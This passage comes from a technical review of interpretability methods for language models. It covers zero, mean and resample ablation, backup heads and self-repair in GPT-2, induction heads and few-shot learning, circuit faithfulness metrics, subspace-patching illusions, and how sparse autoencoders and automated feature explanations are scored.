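| Replaced by its mean (adds 2 to both names) | 1 | 100% |
| Replaced by its output on a random prompt | 5 on half the prompts, −3 on the other half | 50% |

The average lead is 1 after each of the three ablations, but only resample ablation, in the last row, makes the model predict the wrong name. The table doesn't show that zero ablation removes the head's support for both names against other words, such as "the", while mean ablation leaves each name with a boost of 2.

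Each ablation method therefore tests something different. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, so it tests whether the model depends on the head's output at all. Mean ablation removes only the variation, so it tests whether the model depends on the information that differs from prompt to prompt. Resample ablation substitutes information from another prompt and tests whether the model uses it.

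Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance if later layers rely on its average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the name task, and replaced head outputs with their averages instead. They computed these averages separately for each sentence template, using prompts with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and the fact that the head was writing a name, but removed the information about which name was right.

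Mean ablation can make an important head seem unimportant. If a head only promotes names over other words, and does so equally on every prompt, replacing its output with the average changes nothing. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper used zero ablation instead, and interprets a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are completely removed.

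The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods on the individual units that respond most to grammar. The resulting performance drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, average activations were so close to zero that the two methods did almost the same thing. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, which matters because many ablation studies use GPT-2.

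Zero isn't always neutral, either. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Zero is on the "false" side, twice as far from neutral as the activation on a false statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on a scale of this kind and call the position a dose. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average but not for every statement. If one pair of statements gives 2.6 and 2.4, the midpoint is 2.5, and a replacement value of 2 is five times as far from it as either activation is.

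Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. It can delete information the model needs, or "spoof" later layers by giving them false or incoherent information. Only the first kind of harm shows that the component was important. To reduce the second, they search for the constant value that harms the model least. This value doesn't depend on the prompt, so it carries no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does.

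For the median component on the name task, this optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as resample ablation. If Li and Janson are right, most of the damage that the standard methods measure comes from the replacement, not from the loss of the component. A weakness of their method is that on a task where the right answer rarely changes, the best constant may supply the answer.

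As with saliency maps, a simple precaution is to try more than one replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. If a head matters under only one method, the result supports a narrower claim.

### Removing the name mover heads

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reproduced parts of the original study of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The heads did well on every measure except ablation. The average attention weights on the right name were 0.812 for L9H9, 0.742 for L9H6 and 0.460 for L10H0. In a test of the three heads' output matrices, the name they read was among the top five tokens in 96% to 100% of cases.

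The researchers then replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from a corrupted prompt. Of all the heads, these three lowered the right name's lead the most when replaced. But when the researchers replaced all three heads' outputs with averages, the lead rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, even though these heads had seemed to supply the model's answer.

The patching and ablation results are compatible because the two experiments treated the rest of the model differently. During patching, Bayat Makou and colleagues held every other attention head at its normal output. During ablation, they let later heads change their outputs in response. Patching therefore measured what each name mover contributes, while ablation measured what the model loses after other heads have had a chance to compensate.

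Other researchers also found small losses. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the right name's lead fell by 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of 0.28 from a lead of 2.57, or 11%. These studies used different prompts and replacement values, so it isn't surprising that their figures differ.

The reproduction was less successful for the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Patching their input to the queries of name movers L9H9 and L10H0 lowered the correct name's lead, as expected, but doing the same for L9H6 raised it slightly.

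### Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, other components make up for one that researchers have removed. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, they found other heads promoting the right name, and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, and two attended to both names equally and copied them. Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

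When one head backs up another, removing either one alone can make it look useless. Suppose head A adds 4 to the right name's logit, and head B adds 4 only if A is missing. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, because the other head still adds 4. The logit drops by 4 only when both are removed.

Gong and colleagues similarly found that in GPT-2 small, removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless head on every score that uses only its activations, its gradients and the effect of removing it from the intact model, so a researcher has to remove the head it backs up to see its role.

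Their method measures the effect of removing each head with the name movers present and again without them, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, head B's effect grows from 0 to 4. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% when heads were ranked by the best score computed on the intact model.

The method might just have found heads that react to any large disturbance. To check, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen because removing them did similar damage. The known backups then outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, no better than chance. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had found frozen at their normal values. The right name's lead then fell sharply, so these heads'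 response had kept it up.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many components oppose a signal all the time, and that removing the signal also removes this opposition. They dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the correct name's logit and another head responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the name mover then lowers the logit by only 2.5, although no backup has switched on. L10H7 works this way when it suppresses a word that earlier parts of the model predict.

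To test whether some apparent backups are active all along, the researchers varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in four models and measured how 81 neurons and other components responded. Fifty-two opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. A component that switched on only after a failure would probably not have followed a line. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is fairly good evidence that some apparent backups are always active, though most of it comes from a single true-or-false task.

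Both kinds of repair also occur outside GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and the copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer less, until they had almost stopped suppressing it by the tenth removal.

Layer normalisation can also hide the effect of removing a head. It rescales the residual stream, so if the removal reduces the stream's norm, the remaining signals are scaled up. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them, which may not reduce the norm.

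A null ablation result therefore shows only that the model does not need the head on the prompts tested. Before concluding that the head does nothing, a researcher should measure its contribution with the other heads frozen, or remove it together with its likely backups. A small drop in performance calls for the same checks, because other heads may have compensated for most of a large contribution.

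### Induction heads and learning from examples

Researchers have most often used ablation to test whether induction heads enable few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Three studies seem to give different answers.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found large effects from ablating high-scoring heads. They computed prefix-matching scores for every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, then ablated the top 1% and 3%, or about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over ordinary English text, and ablated random heads from the same layers for comparison.

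In one task, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. In another, it had to distinguish pairs such as a fruit and an animal from pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The next table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50.

| Model and task | No ablation | Top 1% | Random 1% | Top 3% | Random 3% |
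|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing the high-scoring heads always had a larger effect than removing random ones, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The pattern was similar on most of the ordinary language tasks the researchers could test. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, for example, removing the top 1% of heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

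Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Doing this to the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after full removal. This is stronger evidence than the ablation alone because it connects the drop in accuracy to a specific attention pattern. But it doesn't show that copying is all the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

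Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, considered another explanation. Some heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, the researchers took each head's average output on normal examples of a task and inserted it into a prompt whose example answers were shuffled. A head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

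They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

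When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did even more. They then removed induction heads again but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

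Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to increase induction instead of removing it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises, each a string of 20 random tokens written twice. They trained other models on ordinary text alone, using the same amount of computation.

They conclude that the exercises reliably increased induction activity. Their measurements support this better for the two smaller model sizes, where strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model had the earlier and higher peaks. The exercises didn't consistently improve few-shot learning at any size. Average scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

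Sabry and Belz also ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. On the simple tasks, this lowered the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model's score by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. In the model trained on copying exercises, the drops were 14.5% and 2.6%. They suggest that the exercises produced redundant induction heads, so the model relied less on any one of them.

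The results for the smallest models are harder to trust. Removing random heads from the ordinary 0.13-billion-parameter model raised its score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. That model has only 12 heads per layer, so the "top 2%" means one head in every layer. The researchers report that only 3 of the 12 heads picked this way had a positive copying score.

### Reconciling the three studies

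Crosbie and Shutova, like Yin and Steinhardt, found that removing all the heads with high prefix-matching scores hurts few-shot learning more than removing random heads. In larger models, this effect nearly vanished only when Yin and Steinhardt kept the function-vector heads in place, which Crosbie and Shutova had not tried. Some of the heads whose removal caused Crosbie and Shutova's large drops in few-shot performance may therefore have mattered because they carried function vectors.

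That doesn't prove that induction is unimportant. A head with high scores on both measures may perform both functions, so sparing it preserves both. The spared heads might also compensate for the removed heads, as the backup name movers do. The selection also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this last problem by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another.

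The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A model labelling letter patterns "Foo" or "Bar" has little to draw on except the examples, so it may need induction more than it would for a familiar language task. Repeating the letter tasks in Llama-3-8B while sparing the function-vector heads would help settle this.

Some of the older evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of the models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The effects also depended on model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy.

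Sabry and Belz asked whether more induction would help a model. Ablation can't answer this, because a model may need some induction but gain nothing from more. In their ablations, as in Crosbie and Shutova's, removing high-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing random ones. But they didn't spare function-vector heads, and their simple tasks come from the same collection that Yin and Steinhardt used to find such heads, so the same doubt applies to their result.

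These results all fit the view that some heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning. They don't show that the score measures what makes those heads matter, or that a head with a higher score matters more.

### One head in eight small models

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) found that high scores were a poor guide to the effect of removing a head. In each of eight small models, the study set the output of the head with the highest prefix-matching score to zero and measured the drop in a score for completing copied sequences. It compared this drop with the effects of removing 24 random heads, and also removed the feed-forward block (MLP) in the same layer. In the last column of the table, a value of 2 means that the drop was two standard deviations larger than the average for random heads.

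| Model | Prefix-matching score | Drop without the head | Drop without the MLP | Standard deviations above random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
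| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The prefix-matching scores were all between 0.869 and 0.978, but removing the head clearly mattered only in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, and less convincingly in Pythia-410M. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M have almost the same score, yet removing the head slightly improved GPT-2 small and damaged OPT-125M far more than random removal did.

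The size of the drop can be misleading without a comparison to random heads. Pythia-70M's drop of 1.41 was the second-largest in the table, but the effects of removing random heads varied so much in that model that the drop wasn't unusual. Pythia-410M's drop was only 0.09, but it stood out more from the effects of removing random heads.

The top heads in the GPT-2 models may still contribute to the task, because the study removed only one head at a time and each model has other heads that might do the same job. In five of the eight models, removing the MLP lowered the score more than removing the head did, so the positive results don't show that attention heads do the copying by themselves. Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction circuits play a causal part in the task, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

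## Scoring a whole circuit

The effect of removing a single head is hard to interpret when other heads can compensate for it. Researchers can instead specify a whole circuit, a set of components and connections claimed to carry out a task, and ablate everything else. If the circuit does the task by itself, the model should still perform the task almost as well as before.

### The faithfulness formula

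Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives this test:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The score can be any measure of the task, such as the right name's lead over the wrong one. The fully ablated score is the model's score with every component ablated. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this form of the formula. A result of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model. Results can also fall below 0 or above 1.

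Suppose the right name's lead is 3.5 in the full model and 3.0 with only the circuit intact. If the fully ablated model has no lead, faithfulness is 3.0/3.5, or 86%. If the fully ablated model still has a lead of 2.0, faithfulness is 1.0/1.5, or 67%. (The example holds the circuit's own score fixed for simplicity. In practice, a different ablation would usually change that too, because the circuit's components read the replaced values.)

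The subtraction is sensible because the circuit isn't responsible for any lead that remains without it. But the score becomes unstable when the full and fully ablated models have similar leads. If the fully ablated model's lead were 3.2, the same circuit would score −67%.

Some researchers leave the subtraction out. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their name circuit in GPT-2 small, which is the circuit's lead as a percentage of the full model's. The choice probably matters little on that task, because a fully ablated model has no information about which name is right. On a task where it does matter, scores of 87% in two papers could represent different results if only one paper used the subtraction.

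Averages can also hide failures. If a circuit scores 50% on one prompt and 150% on another, its average is 100%, although it matches the model on neither. The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 6 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 on both. Averaging the leads first gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Averaging the two percentages, 300% and 50%, gives 175%.

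*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same effect in the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged the leads before computing a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so researchers should report the spread across prompts along with the faithfulness score.

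### How the ablation moves the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the name circuit with several variations of the procedure. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to operate. Resample ablation gave lower scores, and so did ablating at every position. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

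Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the scores. When the researchers also took the circuit's token positions into account, the median was well over 100%, even though this version was the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. They had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so that the right answer is known. One computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and it has a connection that carries only information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection must be in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out.

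Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model. The algorithms used resampling, but the answer key was based on zero ablation, so all three appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues switched to a key based on resampling. They also adapted the two algorithms that had ablated whole components so that they cut single connections, as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Neither key is wrong, and the choice between them depends on whether the researcher counts working out the position as part of the task.

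### High scores and true mechanisms

Mueller and colleagues dealt with this problem by fixing the replacement prompt for every test prompt. They also measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method couldn't score well just because of a lucky choice of size. One of their two summary scores is the area between the resulting curve and a faithfulness of 1. Faithfulness above 1 also counts as an error, and the best score is 0.

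The true circuits in ordinary language models are unknown, so researchers can't check whether the best-scoring circuits match them. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small model to do the name task with a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it, where guessing would give about 0.5. The next table compares the two tests for some of the methods.

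| Method for ranking connections | Distance from the full model in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit in the small model (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), resampling | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps (EAP-IG), resampling | 0.03 | 0.81 |
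| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best result in GPT-2 small but did worse than random ranking at finding the known circuit. This contrast may exaggerate the problem, because the columns come from different models and the researchers used fewer examples for this method, which is slow. In the two EAP rows, which are a fairer comparison, mean ablation does far worse than resampling in the first column and slightly better in the second. Mueller and colleagues expected resampling to do well on faithfulness because the test uses resampling. The recovery results are weak evidence because they come from one small model, but they give no reason to assume that the most faithful circuit is the true one.

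Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for cases where the worse of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in pretrained models, and compared circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They considered a circuit better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. On one task, they counted valid answers instead.

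Depending on the method, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The resulting loss was usually small, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Each of the 100 test prompts was run with three sets of replacement values, so one point is about three of the 300 runs. Some of these reversals are therefore probably noise.

With zero ablation, the rate rose to between 38% and 44%, and the average loss for one method reached 11.8 points. But the test on new prompts always used resampling, so part of this increase comes from the difference between zero ablation and resampling.

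Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation changing the inputs that the circuit's own components receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. Restoring a few connections into a single component was often enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

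Their results also show that matching a model's behaviour is weak evidence that a circuit matches its mechanism. In ten small models with known mechanisms, circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the true mechanism did. In one model, the true mechanism agreed with the full model 97.8% of the time and EAP-IG circuits of the same size agreed 100% of the time, so a researcher choosing by behaviour alone would have rejected the true mechanism.

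### Circuits that look different and work alike

If several circuits can pass the same test, two circuits may differ even when the model does the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this "phantom specialization" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. They divided the words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that sampled words according to their natural frequency. To find circuits, they used ACDC, an algorithm that deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

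The circuits seemed specialised. In four of the five models, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common ones. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. In every model, circuits from the same band also shared more connections than circuits from different bands.

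The last of these differences was small. Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of words differed almost as much as circuits from runs on different kinds.

The next test used the connections that ACDC had found in only one condition. If connections found only for rare words were specific to rare words, for example, adding them should help far more with rare words than with common ones. In the largest model, however, such connections helped almost as much with other kinds of words. Adding them to the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others.

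The researchers also kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, this shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. ACDC seems to choose among interchangeable routes, so requiring a connection to appear in every condition can discard all of them, even though the task needs one.

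A circuit's score also depends on how researchers run it. Many keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm rejected. This can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 points.

A negative result like this needs a positive control, and Makou and colleagues built one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 across rules, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. It could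 still miss differences inside a component or between token positions.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found a shared core that preserved nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. In that study, circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, so that part of the apparent specialisation may be specific to the copying task.

Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model uses two mechanisms. Researchers who make that claim should compare the overlap with the overlap between circuits from repeated runs on the same data, and test each circuit on the other's inputs. They should also account for circuit size, because two random circuits that each keep a fraction p of a model's connections have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p). For circuits that keep half the connections, that is 0.33, so an overlap of 0.35 would be barely above chance. The circuits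 in the largest Pythia model kept about 2.8% of the connections, which gives a chance overlap of 0.014. Their actual overlap was 0.37, about 26 times the chance level.

### Patching a single direction

A circuit of this kind includes or excludes whole connections, but a component's activations can carry several pieces of information at once. Researchers therefore also look for a single direction that carries one of them, and patch only along that direction:

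patched activation = a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

Here a is the activation in the current run, a′ is the activation from the other run, and v is a direction of length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer as expected through a pathway that the model does not normally use, so the change alone does not show that the model stores the information along v.

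Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches from a run with input 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. Patching the third unit would have had the same effect, but this patch left it unchanged. Instead, the patch took the difference between the runs in the first unit and added half of it to the second unit, which is otherwise 0.

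Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the name task, the model passes along a signal about which name came first. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. In the next table, 100% means the patch entirely removed the right name's lead, and above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

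| What the researchers patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP removed almost half the lead, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the disconnected part of the direction, which the MLP's output weights ignore. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one is not evidence that the MLP had learned anything about name order. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the disconnected part, and it was similar to the direction that the name mover heads are most sensitive to.

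The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs that could be patched to change which city the model gave for a landmark, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that a common way of editing facts in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to changing one such direction. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

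Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations routinely vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a direction that faithfully follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part. They conclude that Makelov and colleagues found a fact about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion can reject good directions.

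They demonstrated this on the three-unit network. The part of the third unit's direction that the output weights can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the test would count the third unit as illusory even though it is the only unit that carries the input to the output. This calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to a length of 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the illusory direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot tell the two apart in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also note that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

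Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a component that reliably removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

The comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on the disputed test. Patching the entire layer moved the lead slightly in the wrong direction, so in normal operation this MLP does not supply the name-order signal, whatever one calls the direction inside it. (Atticus Geiger, one of the authors of the reply, later became a co-author of the published version of the original paper.)

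In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend this comparison for every learned direction. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign. The rule is exact in the three-unit network because that network is linear. Patching along the illusory direction adds 4 to the output, patching the third unit adds 4, and patching along the one remaining direction subtracts 4. These effects sum to 4, which is the effect of patching all three units.

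Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects on the answer, so it favours directions that leave out anything that would reduce the effect. In one small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction trained this way in the model's final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess across 14 models.

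Makelov and colleagues' successful direction also scores higher than the whole residual stream, but by a smaller margin (140.7% against 123.6%). The other evidence for that direction is good, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it isolates name order more cleanly than the full activation does.

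## Scoring explanations of features

Makelov and colleagues knew what information they wanted before they searched for a direction that carried it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once, without anyone specifying beforehand what they should mean. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its value and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

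An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have one language model explain each feature and another score the explanation. They also check how well the SAE's reconstructed activations can replace the originals.

### Loss recovered

To check the rebuilt activations, researchers insert them into the model and measure its loss on ordinary text. They usually summarise the result as

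loss recovered = (loss with activations zeroed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with activations zeroed − original loss)

Loss recovered has the same form as faithfulness, with the SAE in place of the circuit. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.35 with the SAE and 10 with the activations zeroed. The loss recovered is (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3.0), or 95%. But a rise of 0.35 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 30% less probability, which may be a large drop in performance for a good model. The percentage is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If zeroing them had raised the loss only to 5, the same SAE would score 83%.

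Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation used for GPT-4. They considered the second measure more natural. It is also easier to interpret, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computation.

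Neither measure shows whether the features correspond to anything the model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%.

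### How language models write and score explanations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the standard method for explaining individual neurons and scoring the explanations, and others later applied it to SAE features. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record where a feature is active. They show some of the strongest examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation such as "math expressions". A second language model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other passages.

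There are three common ways to test the prediction. Suppose a feature is active on words for vehicles, and the explanation says so.

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token. In "Dealers buy vintage cars", it should give "cars" a high number and the other words low ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
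- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. It should say yes to the passage about cars.
- **Fuzzing.** The passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. It should say yes if the mark is on "cars" and no if it is on "soup" in a passage about cooking.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives to simulation that require less compute. Researchers often report these two scores as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones. A scorer that labels every passage active gets 0.5. Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer rates a random active example above a random inactive one.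 Chance level is 0.5 for both measures.

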